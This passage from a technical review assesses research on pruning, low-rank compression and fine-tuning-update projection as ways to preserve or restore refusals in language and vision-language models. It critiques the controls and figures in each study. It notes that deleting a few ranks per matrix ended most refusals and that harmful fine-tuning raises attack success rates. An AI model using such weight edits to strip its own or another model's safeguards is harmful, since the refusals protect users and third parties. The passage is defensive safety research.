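The closest thing to a control is a "one-pass" version that uses the same scores but deletes 3% of weights uniformly. It left 11.2% of answers unsafe and reduced utility to 2.70, so concentrating the deletions in suitable matrices clearly matters. But the two methods may also differ in how much they delete. The stronger method pruned 27 matrices in Mistral-7B (18 attention output and 9 MLP down). If each lost 10% of its weights once, the total would be about 1.1% of the model, and the one-pass version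 would have deleted nearly three times as much.

Si and colleagues compare their method with safety fine-tuning and with prompts that tell the model to put safety first, but not with random pruning or ordinary Wanda. Their comparisons help someone choosing a defence but do not test the score. Deleting 10% of the columns at random from the same 27 matrices would show whether the ratio identifies which columns to remove or only a good set of matrices. A fuller test would rerun the whole search with the safe and unsafe labels shuffled.

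### Keeping what a safety prompt activates

A safety prompt is an instruction to refuse harmful requests, which the developer adds to the user's input. Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, use one to decide which weights to keep in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They show the model 128 images of things such as guns, knives and alcohol, once with the safety prompt and once without. For each input *j* of a layer they compute the change in squared activity, and then score each weight:

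$$S_j=\|A^{S}_j\|_2^2-\|A^{NS}_j\|_2^2,\qquad I(W_{ij})=|W_{ij}|\sqrt{\max(S_j,0)}$$

Here *A*ˢ is the activity with the safety prompt and *A*ᴺˢ is the activity without it. The method deletes the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the weights and does no retraining.

The formula gives a score of zero to every weight whose input becomes less active when the prompt is present, however large the weight is. A weight also scores zero if its input has an activity of 10 in both conditions, but not if that activity rises from 0 to 1. Pruning the lowest-scoring weights could therefore remove some that ordinary tasks depend on. But highly active inputs are rarely equally active in both conditions, so many of their weights still get high scores.

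Li, Wang and Duan tested the pruned models with the safety prompt on three sets of harmful queries and used a classifier to label the answers. The effect varied a lot by model. At 20% pruning, the targeted method lowered LLaVA-Mistral-7B's average share of unsafe answers from 22.0% to 16.1%, while ordinary Wanda lowered it to 20.1%. On Qwen2-VL-7B, ordinary Wanda did slightly better at 20%, with 8.0% unsafe answers against 8.8% for the targeted method. At 50%, the targeted method did clearly better on both models, with 16.5% against Wanda's 29.6% on LLaVA and 0.8% against 10.2% on Qwen.

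Methods that use no safety data also reduced unsafe answers in some cases. Deleting the smallest half of the weights lowered the share of unsafe answers on Qwen from 9.4% to 7.3%. On InstructBLIP, a third model, all four pruning methods lowered this share at 50% sparsity. A classifier may judge a model safe because it can no longer give detailed answers, so fewer unsafe answers at high sparsity may reflect a less capable model.

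To check for this, the team repeated the whole procedure with "You are a helpful assistant" in place of the safety prompt. This is a better control than random deletion because the size of the deletion, the images and the scoring formula all stay the same. The table averages results over two sets of harmful queries and two benchmarks of ordinary questions about images.

| Model and share deleted | Unsafe answers, general prompt | Unsafe answers, safety prompt | Accuracy, general prompt | Accuracy, safety prompt |
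|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 20% | 19.0% | 4.8% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen, 20% | 12.0% | 10.6% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| LLaVA, 50% | 2.7% | 9.4% | 49.7% | 56.2% |
| Qwen, 50% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 62.6% | 73.3% |

LLaVA at 20% is the clearest evidence for the method. Accuracy is nearly equal in the two arms, but scoring with the safety prompt leaves far fewer unsafe answers. On Qwen at the same size, the gap is small. The unpruned model with the safety prompt already gave unsafe answers only 10.9% of the time on these two sets, and pruning hardly changed that rate.

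At 50% pruning, the general prompt made Qwen as safe as the safety prompt did, and made LLaVA safer, but it reduced accuracy far more. Li, Wang and Duan attribute its safety gains to lost capacity. The advantage of the safety prompt at this level is that the pruned model stays useful. The 50% results therefore don't show that the safety gains come from scoring with the safety prompt.

The two procedures also delete many of the same weights. Their overlap (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either) ranges from roughly 50% to 75%. An overlap of 75% means that about 86% of each set also appears in the other. Two random selections would have an overlap of 11% if each contained 20% of the weights, and 33% if each contained half. The difference between the two outcomes therefore comes from the minority of weights that only one procedure deletes.

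The method also worked on Llama2-7B-chat, the text model that Wei and colleagues used. Without a safety prompt at test time, deleting 50% of the weights raised the share of 2,250 jailbreak prompts that the model answered safely from 69.6% to 91.6%, while ordinary Wanda raised it to 75.2%. The accuracy loss was more serious than the paper suggests. On one four-option benchmark, accuracy fell from 33.2% to 28.8%, losing more than half the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. On a two-option benchmark, it fell only from 69.7% to 66.9%.

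Vicuna-7B gave safe answers to only 5.4% of the same prompts, and pruning half its weights raised this to 6.3%. With the safety prompt present, pruning lowered the rate from 13.0% to 8.2%. The method seems to work only on models that already refuse fairly often.

The comparison does not include random pruning, although the general-prompt arm is a more informative control at equal size. The safety tests contain only harmful queries, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Ordinary benchmark accuracy rules out a model that refuses everything, but the model could still tend to refuse harmless questions about knives or medicine. Across six repeated runs, results at 50% also depended heavily on which 128 images the team used.

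### Protecting refusals during compression

Compression studies also test the low end of the ranking, but they aim to reduce the computing resources a model needs. Weights with little value for ordinary tasks may still matter for refusals. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) modifies Probe Pruning, which chooses which weights to skip for each batch of prompts instead of deleting them permanently. Both the original and modified versions skip columns in the attention output and MLP down matrices, and leave the first six and last three layers intact.

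Probe Pruning runs a small part of the input a few layers ahead and uses the resulting activity to decide which columns to keep. Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, a modified version, first compares that activity with stored averages from harmful and benign prompts. If the activity is sufficiently closer to the harmful average, the method keeps the columns most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all columns, and chooses the rest by the usual score.

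With 30% of the columns removed, Llama2-7B-chat refused 57% of prompts from a collection of jailbreaks under the modified method, 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% under random pruning. The 50% improvement in the abstract is the relative gain over Probe Pruning, a difference of 19 percentage points. On Gemma 3 12B, the modified method's refusal rate was 13% higher than Probe Pruning's and 48% higher than random pruning's, also in relative terms.

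On Llama 2, ordinary Probe Pruning, whose scores preserve general ability, seems to have preserved refusals only slightly better than random pruning did. This supports the concern behind the safety-targeted method. The evidence would be stronger if Patel and colleagues had also reported how much general ability the model kept under each kind of pruning, but they report only refusal rates for random pruning and use no standard utility benchmark.

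The paper compares the two probe methods with the unpruned model on how they classify and handle prompts. On Llama 2, the results table gives an accuracy of 74.1% for the modified method and 62.4% for ordinary Probe Pruning, though the text gives the second figure as 57.5%. The modified method's higher refusal rate is therefore probably not just the result of refusing prompts indiscriminately.

The protected columns may not be specific to safety, because the columns most active on harmful prompts probably include many that are active on any prompt. Protecting the same number of columns, chosen for being most active on benign prompts, would test this. If that preserved refusals equally well, the benefit would come from keeping highly active columns, whatever their role. Patel and colleagues also caution that the lower toxicity they measured at high pruning ratios may reflect flatter, less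 coherent text.

### Restoring deleted weights

Li and colleagues developed Hierarchical Safety Realignment, which restores selected safety weights in models that ordinary compression has damaged. They tested it on six vision-language models after deleting half the weights with Wanda. This pruning had raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by 2.7 to 15.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

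The compression method also made a large difference to safety at equal sparsity. On Qwen2.5-VL, deleting half the weights gave an attack success rate of 14.5% with Wanda, 6.4% with SNIP and 3.1% with SparseGPT. Average utility differed by at most 1.5 points across the three methods. The safety lost by deleting the least useful weights therefore depends greatly on how the method scores usefulness.

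After Wanda pruning, restoration recovered 27% of the lost safety in Qwen2.5-VL, 35% in Qwen2-VL, and 15% and 17% in the two models built on Llama 3. LLaVA-Mistral had lost only about three points, and restoration recovered slightly more than that, bringing it from 17.6% back to 14.6%.

These gains required restoring very few weights. In Qwen2.5-VL, the method restored two in every million, or several thousand in a model of this size. This removed about 33 successful attacks out of 968 across the two safety benchmarks. For LLaVA-Llama3, the average ASR fell by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

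The missing control is to restore the same number of deleted weights, chosen at random, both in the selected heads and elsewhere. Any small edit can change borderline answers in either direction, so repeated random restorations would show how large such accidental changes are.

Li and colleagues compared selective restoration with restoring all the deleted weights in the chosen heads. In Qwen2.5-VL, restoring whole heads put back 650 times as many weights and left the ASR on one benchmark at 9.4%, compared with 9.0% for selective restoration. They take the difference as evidence that some of the extra weights harm safety, but it amounts to only two of the benchmark's 500 prompts, and in LLaVA-Llama3 it was one prompt. The comparison does show that restoring the extra weights brought no measurable safety benefit, which makes the selected weights look more important.

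The weights chosen for their role in refusals may not matter only for safety, though. When Li and colleagues deleted 60% of Qwen2-VL's weights instead of half, the model was badly damaged, and restoring the chosen weights improved its ordinary ability far more than its refusals. Average utility rose from 48.2 to 63.4, while ASR fell only from 27.1% to 25.6%.

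## Removing small singular values

Wei and colleagues used refusals to find the weakest output directions. Deleting the smallest singular components of the weight matrix itself seems like a good baseline for a safety-targeted deletion, because the choice of components doesn't depend on refusals and the edit barely changes the matrix. It is harmless only if those components are noise, though, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether they are.

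### Gains from deleting small components

Sharma, Ash and Misra reported in *The Truth is in There* (2023) that deleting small components can make a model more accurate. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), replaces a weight matrix with a version that keeps only its largest components. Its three settings are the matrix type, the layer, and the share of components to keep. The researchers tried many combinations on a fifth of each dataset, picked the most accurate one and tested it on the rest.

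Editing a single matrix of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, raised its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0%. Editing several layers raised it to 29.2%. Llama 2 7B gained only two percentage points on the same questions, but its accuracy on a reasoning benchmark rose from 44.8% to 63.4%. Accuracy improved in 22 of the 24 combinations of three models and eight datasets.

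To see what the deleted components contained, Sharma and colleagues kept only the small ones. On questions that LASER had corrected, the model then gave either a common word such as "the" or a wrong answer of the right kind. For the original language of the Soviet film *Hussar Ballad*, it answered Portuguese instead of Russian. They suggest that small components favour competing answers, and that the full matrix blends all the answers into a generic word. LASER's gains were largest for facts that appear rarely in the training data.

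Components that produce the name of a language when the question asks for one carry information, so they are not strictly noise, although that information made the answers to these questions worse.

LASER is also limited evidence that removing the smallest components is a harmless baseline. It often deletes over 90% of a matrix's components, so most of them are not especially small. The benefits came mainly from deletions in later MLP layers, and similar deletions in early MLP layers did harm. Because the search kept the best edit it found, the results show only that some deletions help, and most could still do damage.

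LASER can also raise accuracy while making other measures worse. When GPT-J had to infer a person's gender from a short biography, LASER raised accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5%, but the loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20. The model ranked the right answer above the alternative more often but gave it less probability on average. On text like GPT-J's training data, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after edits to the MLP input matrices.

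### Losses in fine-tuned models

Hsu, Hua and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier, in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*. They took a 12-layer BERT trained to rate how similar two sentences are, ranked each layer's singular values by size, split them into ten equal groups, and deleted one group at a time from every layer. Deleting the smallest tenth hurt the model as much as deleting the second-largest tenth. If small singular values were unimportant, the damage should have shrunk steadily from the largest group to the smallest.

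They also compressed BERT by keeping only the largest third of the components. Its average score on seven language tasks fell from 84.1 to 42.9. With the same number of components, their own loss-weighted method, FWSVD, scored 59.4. Plain SVD had therefore removed useful information that another method could keep at the same size.

Further training on each task brought the plain SVD model back to 80.1 and the FWSVD model to 82.2. A similar recovery could mislead an engineer who compresses a chat model, because retraining on ordinary tasks might restore the model's benchmark scores but not its refusals.

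### Comparison with a random matrix

Staats and colleagues looked for signs of learning in the singular values themselves. A weight matrix starts out as random numbers, and the Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of a large random matrix. If the matrix has *m* rows and *n* columns, and its entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, nearly all its singular values lie between

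$$\sigma\,\left|\sqrt{n}-\sqrt{m}\right| \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\left(\sqrt{n}+\sqrt{m}\right)$$

Values outside this range are evidence that training has shaped the matrix.

The lower limit depends on the matrix's shape. In a square matrix it is zero, so the smallest components contribute almost nothing even before training. An MLP up matrix in BERT has four times as many rows as columns, so its lower limit is a third of the upper one. Under the law, the smallest tenth of the components holds about 0.08% of the squared norm in a random square matrix and about 3.3% in a random four-to-one matrix. Deleting the smallest tenth from every matrix therefore changes the MLP matrix much more than the square attention matrices.

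Staats and colleagues argue that a matrix's shape also affects what training can do. Many directions in a square matrix start with strength near zero, so shrinking them further changes little. In a matrix that isn't square, every direction starts with some strength, and training can reduce one relative to the others, so a small singular value can be something the model learned.

They compared the law with the weights of BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three models, query matrices had many more singular values above the random range than attention output matrices, whose values stayed close to it. The table shows where they found values below the range in the tenth block of Pythia and Llama.

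| Matrix | Pythia 410M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | No | No |
| Key and value | No | Yes |
| Attention output | No | No |
| Gate | Not in this model | Yes |
| Up | Yes | Yes |
| Down | Yes | No |

Most of the attention entries follow from the shape of the matrices. For a square matrix the lower limit is zero, and singular values can't be negative, so none can fall below it. The key and value matrices are square in Pythia but not in Llama 3.1 8B, so only Llama's could have such values. A "no" for a square matrix therefore doesn't indicate whether its smallest components are noise. In the fifth block of Llama, the smallest directions of the square query matrix lined up with the main axes of the layer's inputs.

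Staats and colleagues also tracked this alignment during Pythia's training. The directions with the largest singular values aligned with the inputs within the first 1,000 updates, while those with the smallest values in the MLP aligned only in the later stages. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SMoA*, repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B and found aligned directions with singular values outside the random range. They seem to mean mainly values above the range, so their result adds little about the smallest ones.

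If a component agrees with the Marchenko–Pastur law, training probably left it unchanged, but the rest of the network may still depend on it. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at random values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when they trained every layer. They then deleted singular values making up 80% of the total in the first two layers of each model. The fully trained model still scored 50%, but the frozen one fell to chance. Its later layers had learned to use the output of a random matrix, and they failed when that output changed.

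### Deleting one tenth at a time

To test the components directly, Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each Pythia matrix into tenths and deleted one tenth from every matrix of a given type. They then measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity sharply for every type of matrix. For the query, key and value matrices, the rise shrank as the removed singular values got smaller. Attention output matrices were less sensitive overall.

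The up and down matrices were exceptions: deleting the smallest tenth of their singular values raised perplexity more than deleting the tenths in the middle. All the deletions had equal rank, and deleting the smallest tenth always removes the least squared norm, so the size of the edit cannot explain the larger increase. For these matrices, a low singular value is a poor indicator of importance, even in a model without fine-tuning.

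Staats and colleagues next examined why LASER conflicted with the earlier BERT results. Sharma and colleagues had edited pretrained models and tested them without further training, whereas Hsu and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT before deleting anything. Staats and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning made small components important. To test this, they deleted one tenth of the singular values from every BERT matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

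Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the error bars from five random seeds, but deleting the smallest tenth after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy. Removing the largest tenth was harmful both before and after fine-tuning, and removing it afterward brought accuracy close to chance.

Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works largely through the small components. That is plausible, but the two arms also differ in whether the model is trained after the deletion. Such training can compensate for missing components, as in the older BERT experiment, where retraining raised performance from 42.9 to 80.1. A third arm could separate these explanations by fine-tuning the model, deleting the smallest tenth of the components and fine-tuning again for the same length of time. If accuracy returned, most of the gap between the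 original arms could be due to training after the deletion.

The results may also conflict because LASER usually edits one matrix, chosen because editing it helps, while the BERT experiments edited every layer at once. Running the BERT experiment on a model without fine-tuning, or the LASER search on a fine-tuned one, would show how much fine-tuning matters.

The amount of fine-tuning may matter too. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a personal project that has not been peer reviewed, tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Small singular values were essential for complex tasks early in fine-tuning but became less important with longer training. Most of the important ones were in the early feed-forward layers, where LASER also harmed GPT-J. If the same holds for safety training, a heavily trained chat model might depend less on its small singular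 values than a lightly trained one.

### Refusals after SVD compression

Staats and colleagues suggest that alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, may rely on small singular values, as training on BoolQ seemed to. If so, removing those values from an aligned model could erase the alignment. They also use this idea to explain LASER's gains, since alignment can lower performance on some tasks. The idea cannot explain the gains on GPT-J, a pretrained model with no alignment to remove.

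The February 2025 version of their paper makes this suggestion without measuring refusals. Its deletion experiments use Pythia 410M and BERT, neither of which is a chat model with safety training. The Llama model whose spectrum they examined is also a base version. The experiments measure perplexity and accuracy on BoolQ, so the evidence for an effect on safety is an analogy between two kinds of fine-tuning.

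The abstract of the later version, published at NeurIPS, no longer mentions alignment. It reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential tenth, and it presents a mathematical model of how small components can carry more information than larger ones.

Compression research doesn't fill the gap because it has mostly measured other things. *LowRankArena* (2026), a platform for comparing SVD methods under equal conditions, examines whether reported accuracy gains hold up, how SVD compares with structured pruning, and whether the smaller models run faster. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) proposes a new method and encourages users to evaluate compressed models for safety themselves. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does measure attack success rates, but after pruning and quantization,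 which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Shortcuts in the Tail* includes deletions of bottom and random components, but it decomposes fine-tuning updates and measures reliance on misleading cues.

The missing experiment would apply the Pythia procedure to a chat model. A researcher could delete each tenth of Llama2-7B-chat's weight components in turn, one matrix type at a time, and measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests, coherence and ordinary accuracy. Every matrix in this model has 4,096 components, so a tenth is about 410. Repeating the deletions on the base model would show how much of the damage to performance on ordinary text is unrelated to alignment.

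Removing a random tenth of the components would be a harsh control, because on average it would remove 41 of the 410 largest in each matrix. If the researcher edited all 224 matrices at once, about 22 of them would lose their single largest component, which could wreck the model. The researcher could avoid this by drawing the random components from outside the largest tenth, or by comparing the smallest tenth with components from the middle of the range. The researcher would still need to compare refusals at equal accuracy.

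If refusals fell while accuracy and perplexity held steady, that would support Staats and colleagues' suggestion. Results may differ between models, since key and value matrices are square in Llama2-7B-chat but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Until someone runs this test, researchers who want a mild low-singular-value control could remove small singular values only from the attention output matrices, where Staats and colleagues found the least sign of learning, and check that neither ordinary accuracy nor refusals drop.

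## Projecting and pruning fine-tuning updates

Developers often fine-tune a chat model for their own tasks, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. The fine-tuning update is the difference between the weights before and after this training. Several repair methods assume that a few directions in the update cause the loss of safety, and they try to delete those directions while keeping the rest of what the model learned.

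### Keeping only the alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model's alignment update (the aligned weights minus the base weights) and a narrower safety update, which they made by fine-tuning base models only on answers labelled safe. The main experiment has three steps:

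1. Decompose the alignment update of each matrix, take its top *k* output directions and form the projection *P* onto them.
2. Fine-tune the aligned model on 20,000 maths problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Each run produces a new update Δ.
3. Add only *P*Δ, the part of the new update along the alignment directions, to the aligned model and test it.

They measured utility as accuracy on school maths problems. For harmfulness, GPT-4o-mini rated replies to AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5.

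If the alignment directions were specific to safety, they should capture much more of the harmful training than of the maths training. To check this, Ponkshe and colleagues computed the share of the update's squared norm that each projection keeps:

$$\frac{\|P\Delta\|_F^2}{\|\Delta\|_F^2}$$

This share rose in proportion to *k* for both kinds of training. It was about the same for the top alignment directions as for the two controls, which were randomly drawn singular vectors of the alignment update and a subspace from a random matrix. So neither kind of training was concentrated in the top alignment directions. The controls are unusually fair because using the same *k* matches both the rank and the squared norm.

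The three subspaces still had different effects on behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the full maths update raised accuracy from 0.13 to 0.36, and the full harmful update raised harmfulness from 2.80 to 4.07. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.30 and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.41. The table shows the results of keeping only some of the directions.

| Model and share of directions kept | Accuracy: top directions | Accuracy: random vectors | Accuracy: random subspace | Harmfulness: top directions | Harmfulness: random vectors | Harmfulness: random subspace |
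|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 25% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 3.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, 25% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Llama 2 7B, 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 2.15 |

In Llama 3.2 1B, the top quarter of the alignment directions produced 35% of the gain in maths and 39% of the rise in harmfulness. A random quarter produced 13% to 17% of the maths gain and 20% to 24% of the rise in harmfulness. The top directions therefore strengthened useful and harmful training by similar amounts. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change to the weights along these directions has a large effect, and that the directions do not encode safety in particular.

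Llama 2 7B fits this conclusion less well. The top quarter of alignment directions produced 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter. It also produced 40% of the maths gain, compared with 30% for a random quarter, but that difference is only one percentage point of accuracy and could easily be chance. The difference in harmfulness is 0.43, whereas the two random controls never differed by more than 0.16 at the same size in any model. The top alignment directions may therefore matter more for harmful training than for maths in this model, although there was little room for a difference in its maths score.

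In the two smaller Qwen models, the lower harmfulness scores are unlikely to come from broken text or excessive refusals, because accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark hardly changed under any projection and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 1.5B did not separate safety from maths either. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same pattern after safety-tuning Llama 3.2 1B with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

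### Removing the alignment directions

In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on maths data mixed with harmful examples, which made up 20% of the total. They then removed the part of the update along the top alignment directions, leaving (*I* − *P*)Δ. They report that utility and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the top directions reduced utility more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

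However, the table of results for this experiment doesn't match that description. Its caption refers to parallel projection, which keeps the chosen directions, and the results are consistent with the caption. For Llama 3.2 1B, the aligned model scored 0.13 and the fully fine-tuned one 0.37. Accuracy is 0.14 when the fraction of directions is 1% and 0.33 when it is 99%. If the experiment had removed the chosen directions, accuracy at 1% should have stayed near 0.37.

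Utility in the rows for the top directions is mostly equal to or higher than in the random rows. If the columns instead showed the fraction of directions left after removal, it should be lower, since removing the top directions supposedly did more damage.

The table also seems to contain copying errors. For Llama 2 7B, the harmfulness scores for the top directions and the random subspace are identical at all five sizes. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the main text and the appendix give different utility scores for the top directions, and the main text's scores match those from the maths-only experiment. The claim about removing directions therefore depends on the paper's plots, and the table adds evidence only about keeping them.

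Some of the harmfulness scores also cover too narrow a range to be informative. Training on the mixture raised the score only from 1.30 to 1.96 in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 3.41 to 3.65 in the safety-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama increase of 0.24 is only slightly more than the 0.16 by which two random controls could differ.

The safety-tuned models were also not very safe to begin with. Safety tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74. Results from this narrower safety update are therefore weak evidence about thorough safety training.

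### Overlap between updates

Safety might still occupy directions outside the top of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for these by comparing updates with one another. For each update, they took the fewest top directions that together held a chosen share of its squared norm. If *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ contain the *k*₁ and *k*₂ directions of two updates, their overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

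The overlap is 0 when the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger.

Two unrelated subspaces also overlap. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random direction has on average *k*₂/*d* of its squared length inside a *k*₂-dimensional subspace. Adding this up over the *k*₁ directions of the other subspace and dividing by the smaller of *k*₁ and *k*₂ gives a chance level of max(*k*₁, *k*₂)/*d*. Two random subspaces with 400 and 1,000 directions out of 4,096 would overlap by about 0.24.

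Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. If there were a shared safety subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap strongly, because they move safety in opposite directions and the measure ignores sign. But in the aligned models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer. In the safety-tuned models, the maths and safety updates overlapped most.

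The result for the aligned models may have a simpler explanation. The maths and harmful updates started from the same weights and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from a company's much longer training process. Fine-tuning on a second harmless task, such as summarising, would show how much two updates overlap just because they share starting weights and settings. This explanation doesn't fit the safety-tuned models, where the two closest updates started from different weights.

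Ponkshe and colleagues similarly compared the models' internal activity on maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the maths prompts. But this measure, like ActSVD, ignores sign, so it could miss a difference between them.

### Compatibility with isolated ranks

Wei and colleagues ended most refusals in Llama2-7B-chat by deleting six ranks per matrix, with no measurable loss of accuracy. This result can be reconciled with the claim by Ponkshe and colleagues that safety has no subspace of its own, because the two studies chose directions differently. Wei and colleagues spared the directions used for ordinary text, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues took the largest directions of an update without protecting any.

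The difference in size also matters. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested has 40 directions. If six directions were specific to safety but alignment had changed the matrix only slightly along them, the top 40 could exclude all six. A subspace of 1,024 directions might include them, but the more than a thousand other directions would hide their effect.

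Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that there may be safety directions these updates cannot reveal, so their title, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, is a stronger claim than their experiments support. A direct test would be to find safety directions with Wei and colleagues' method, project the maths and harmful updates onto them, and compare the results with projections onto random subspaces of the same size.

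### Why shrinking an update can restore safety

The random controls also show that deleting part of an update can restore safety even if that part has no special connection to safety. In Llama 2 7B, removing a random half of the directions from the harmful update lowered harmfulness from 3.41 to about 2.1. The aligned model scored 1.74, so this undid at least three quarters of the damage. Removing a random half of the maths update left half of the maths gain intact.

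Deleting part of an update moves the model back towards the safe version from which fine-tuning started. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the whole update by a number γ between 0 and 1:

$$W = W_{\text{aligned}} + \gamma\,\Delta$$

The model is the aligned one at γ = 0 and the fine-tuned one at γ = 1. Projecting onto a random subspace of *k* out of *d* directions has the same effect on average as setting γ = *k*/*d*, with some random variation.

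Shrinking a fine-tuning update can remove more harm than utility because an aligned model usually refuses by a wide margin. Suppose the probability of complying with a harmful request is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), where *s* is −4 in the aligned model. If harmful training raises *s* by 5, to 1, the probability rises from 2% to 73%. If half the update raises *s* by 2.5, to −1.5, the probability is 18%, so halving the update removes 77% of the rise.

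If maths training raises *s* from −1 to 2 on a typical problem, the chance of a correct answer rises from 27% to 88%. Applying only half the update gives a 62% chance, which keeps 58% of the gain. Shrinking the update therefore seems to target safety, although it scales every direction equally.

The effect should be weaker in a model that starts with a smaller margin, and Llama 3.2 1B fits this prediction. Its aligned version already had a harmfulness score of 2.80. Keeping a random half of the directions preserved 39% to 43% of the maths gain and 43% to 45% of the rise in harmfulness, so random removal did not reduce harmfulness proportionally more than it reduced the maths gain. Two models are too few to confirm the explanation, but any method that restores safety by cutting an update should be compared with simply shrinking the update.

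Matching the squared norm is not enough for that comparison. An update with γ = 0.5 keeps 25% of its squared norm but moves every weight half as far as full fine-tuning did. A random projection that keeps 25% of the squared norm moves the weights a quarter as far on average. Trying several values of γ and comparing safety at equal utility would give a clearer answer.

### Pruning whole adapters

Most repair methods work on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute and memory. LoRA freezes the original matrix and trains an update of the form Δ = *BA*, where *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows. The rank *r* is often 8 or 16. Each pair of *B* and *A* is called an adapter, and deleting it restores the aligned model's matrix exactly.

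Huang and colleagues' Antidote (2024) is an earlier method that prunes after fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues describe it as removing parameters identified as harmful, so it works on individual parameters rather than whole adapters.

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong et al., 2025) presents SPLoRA, which deletes whole adapters. SPLoRA projects each adapter's update onto a subspace built from *M*, the difference between the aligned and base weights, and measures how far the update is from its projection. It deletes the ten adapters with the largest distances. Llama2-7B-chat has 128 adapters in this setup, one for each of the four attention matrices in each of the 32 blocks, so this removes about 8% of them.

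The printed formula for the projection, *M*(*M*ᵀ*M*)⁻¹*M*ᵀ, reduces to the identity matrix for any square *M* that has an inverse. Llama 2's attention matrices are square, so the distance would be zero for every adapter if *M* has an inverse. The experiments presumably use an approximate projection, since otherwise the ranking would reflect only rounding errors.

The distance also depends on the size of the update. If the projection removed the same share of every adapter, the largest updates would have the largest distances. SPLoRA may therefore work partly by deleting the largest updates, which shrinks the total update.

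Ao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. This raised ASR from 5.2% to 25.3%, and SPLoRA lowered it to 6.9%. Summary quality, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, hardly changed (31.0 before pruning and 30.9 after). In Gemma 7B, SPLoRA lowered ASR from 70.5% to 25.6%, still well above the original 9.3%.

The study does not test deleting ten adapters at random or deleting the ten with the smallest distances, but two of its comparisons are informative. One varies the number of adapters deleted from Llama 2.

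| Adapters deleted | ASR | Summary quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 31.0 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 29.8 |
| 10 | 6.9% | 30.9 |
| 15 | 7.6% | 28.8 |
| 20 | 8.6% | 28.5 |

Removing five adapters, or 4% of them, produced most of the gain. Shrinking all the adapters by 4% would probably do much less, so either those five matter a great deal or they are much larger than the others. Deleting more than ten adapters did not lower ASR further, although it should have if the gain came simply from shrinking the update. However, the differences are small and the table has no error bars.

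The other comparison changes how the method chooses adapters. SafeLoRA, which Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces adapters with their projections instead of deleting them. It selects the ten adapters whose directions differ most from those of their projections, mostly in the first and last blocks. Ao and colleagues also replaced ten adapters with their projections, but chose them with their own score, which selected blocks throughout the network. ASR was 6.7% with their selection and 8.6% with SafeLoRA's. Two quite different selections had nearly the same effect, so the choice of adapters may not matter much. Replacing ten random adapters would test this directly.

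### Scoring adapters by their largest singular value

SPLoRA needs both the base model and the aligned model, and developers don't always release both. Ao and Rumchurn (2025), in *S³LoRA*, avoid this requirement by looking only at the adapter. They score each one by the share of its largest singular value in the sum of the top *h*:

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots+\sigma_h}$$

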